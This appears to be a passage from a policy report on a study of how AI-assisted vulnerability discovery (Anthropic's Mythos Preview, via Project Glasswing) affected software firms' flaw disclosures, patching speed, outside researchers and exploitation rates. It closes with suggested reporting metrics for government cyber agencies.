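Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 more per firm each month, from an earlier average of 29. The estimate is rough because it covers only thirteen firms, and the true increase could plausibly be from 40% to 240%. The simple average rose much more, from 29 to 116 a month, mainly because Microsoft and Google disclosed many more flaws than before. Mosk's main estimate limits the influence of such large firms by measuring each firm's growth in proportion to its size.

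Many of the additional flaws were serious. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash or a crafted input can confirm.

The firms don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old flaws, which would have lengthened the median wait between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw. That wait fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month.

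Mythos Preview may not have caused the whole increase. Anthropic's ban also kept Chinese firms from using Claude Opus 4.6, a public model released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing firms starting in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That figure may be too low, because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the separate change would have included some of its effect.

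Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, and found a smaller increase of about 40%. Mosk ended this comparison at the end of May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, so it covers only the first two months of access. The increase over the Chinese firms was also modest in those months, at roughly 27% in the first and 68% in the second. Oracle's disclosures rose from 67 a month in April and May to more than 700 a month from June to September. Anthropic hadn't named the firms it admitted in June, so Mosk could not tell whether Oracle was using Mythos Preview by then.

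The extra discoveries did not visibly slow repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and publishes the flaw once the vendor has released a fix. Firms with access took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Before they had access, the firms fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days.

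This test covers only flaws that already have a fix, so it could miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones. Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms. Many of the undisclosed flaws may still be waiting for a fix.

### Where outside researchers went

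Large vendors also rely on outside researchers, who search their products for flaws and collect a bounty for each valid report. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with vendors' teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to be active in any given month.

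For individual researchers, the change was small. Those who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing firms' code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of that decline may continue an earlier trend. Overall, outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled. Most of the increase came from people who had received no credit in 2024, and they more than replaced the researchers who had moved on.

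An agency could welcome a similar shift. If its search of docbadge led an experienced researcher to examine a library that nobody else was checking, both docbadge and that library would become safer.

### What a falling share of exploited flaws means

Disclosing more flaws could help attackers, who also read the announcements. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

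If attackers exploit a smaller share of disclosed flaws but the same number, this can mean that defence has improved or only that firms are disclosing more flaws. Suppose a group of firms used to disclose 400 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited 6, and now discloses 1,000, of which attackers still exploit 6. The share has fallen from 1.5% to 0.6%.

| Situation | Disclosed | Exploited | Share | Exploited if the firms had no access | Flaws kept from attackers |
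|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 6 | 0 |
| Merely more disclosures | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 6 | 0 |
| Better defence, while attackers also improve | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 10 | 4 |
| Better defence, while attackers stay the same | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 6 | 4 |

The two middle rows look identical in public data. In one, disclosures have increased, but the model has found 600 flaws that attackers would never have used. In the other, attackers have improved and would have exploited ten flaws, but the firms fixed four of them first.

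A comparison with similar firms that lack access can separate the two explanations, because improved attackers would exploit more of those firms' flaws too. Mosk's comparison with the large non-Chinese firms found no significant difference in the number of flaws exploited. That result doesn't support the idea of better defence, but it doesn't rule it out either, because exploited flaws are so rare that the margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about 40%.

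Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive and attributes it to dilution, meaning that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same while the total number disclosed grew. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers exploit the same number, a share of 1.4% drops to about 0.6%, which accounts for most of the 0.9-point fall.

The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones. This does not by itself show better defence. Many zero-days come to light only because someone notices an attack, while a model that scans code finds flaws without waiting for one, so adding hundreds of flaws from scans lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If defenders were reaching flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days should fall too, but it stayed at about four a month.

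The result does suggest that attackers weren't using most of the additional flaws, which would have to be true if defenders were getting ahead. Mosk argues that any fall in the number of zero-days would come later, because in mid-2026 attackers were using ones they had largely developed before the launch.

Mosk also found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers in the first few months. A standard scoring system rated the additional flaws just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, but attackers did not exploit noticeably more flaws.

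### Limits of the study

Anthropic chose the thirteen firms. All are large and American, and most are important software producers. A small vendor, or the three docbadge volunteers, might have coped much worse with a large number of reports. The Chinese firms had Chinese AI models, so the study measures what Mythos Preview added compared with weaker AI, not what AI adds compared with no AI.

If the Chinese authorities had tightened their disclosure rules after April, Chinese firms would have published fewer flaws and the comparison would have overstated the effect of access. Mosk found no sign of tightening. Chinese vendors issued CVE numbers for 62 of their own flaws a month after the launch, up from 46, and the share published through independent issuers barely changed.

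The slow detection of attacks on Chinese products is a bigger problem for the exploitation results. The first evidence of an attack on these products appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. In the main comparison period, the catalogues list only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, so the fall relative to Chinese firms depends on very few cases.

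Six months is also a short time to observe attackers adapting. The study has no data on whether users installed the patches, and customers who never update would be no safer even if firms disclosed and fixed twice as many flaws.

The study is indirect evidence for governments because it concerns companies, which can order their engineers to fix their own products. A cyber agency usually has to persuade someone else to make the fix. The results apply most directly to a government that searches code it wrote itself, as British departments did in their hackathons.

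### Other evidence from 2026

VulnCheck's data suggest that attackers don't particularly favour flaws found with AI. Garrity identified 1,061 such flaws, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that the list combined Garrity's own tracking of Glasswing with records from a research initiative at Berkeley. Garrity considers 1.3% close to the general rate of 1.4%, but with only 14 cases the true figure could be from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The general rate is also calculated differently, by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones, by the number of new CVEs. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw is published.

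VulnCheck's wider figures are another reason to suspect dilution. New CVEs rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports a similar gap in the second quarter, when disclosures rose by 36% and additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws by 10%. The exploited share was therefore falling across the industry, including at firms without Mythos Preview.

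Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found more cause for concern, concluding that AI was changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the group recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds. Monthly disclosures doubled over the same eight months, and attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, most of the growth came from quick attacks on flaws that were already public, which faster patching could have prevented.

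Google's 0.23% is about a sixth of VulnCheck's 1.4%, largely because Google and VulnCheck count different things. An agency that wants to follow the trend should use the same source throughout.

Half of the flaws whose discovery Google attributed to AI could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 39% of the AI-discovered flaws low risk, compared with 69% of the others. These differences probably reflect where people use the models more than what the models do best, because research programmes tend to use AI on sensitive systems. Public records also undercount AI discoveries, since CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud providers often fix flaws without disclosing them.

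Defenders may have only days to respond once a flaw is disclosed. For example, an AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven.

Many organisations patch far more slowly than that. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service management providers, which run systems for other organisations, took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Patching in public administration often takes that long too, according to it-daily. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days for the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, so a provider that took more than three months would have installed the patch too late for over half of them.

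ENISA's cybersecurity index gives the EU an average of 71.53 out of 100. The index tracks national policy and practice, and Zorz notes that a high score is a poor guide to how quickly a supplier patches.

### Figures an agency could publish

A single agency can't expect to measure its effect on attackers. If attackers exploit 1% of flaws, the agency would need about 4,700 flaws from software it had searched and another 4,700 from similar software it hadn't to have an 80% chance of detecting that its search had halved the rate. It can still publish its few cases so that others can combine them, but it will learn more from its figures on repairs.

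The table suggests six figures, with invented results for one quarter.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of the model's reports that maintainers confirmed | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Share of confirmed flaws with a fix within 90 days of the report | 96 of 240 (40%) |
| Share of government systems running the fixed version 30 days after its release | 70% |
| Flaws that attackers were already using at publication | 1 |
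| Flaws that attackers began using within 90 days of publication | 2 |
| Cost per repaired flaw, including staff time | $1,400 |

These figures include no product names or descriptions of flaws. The agency should combine the figures for all the software it searched, because if it had examined only docbadge that quarter, attackers could learn from the second row that docbadge still had many unfixed flaws. It should also wait about six months before publishing, so that the full 90 days have passed for every flaw.

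An intelligence agency could make its results look better by leaving out flaws it had decided to keep secret, so an auditor with access to its files should check the totals. Every agency should also publish whatever comparable figures it has for the year before it got the model. Without them, nobody can tell whether fixing 40% of flaws within 90 days is an improvement.
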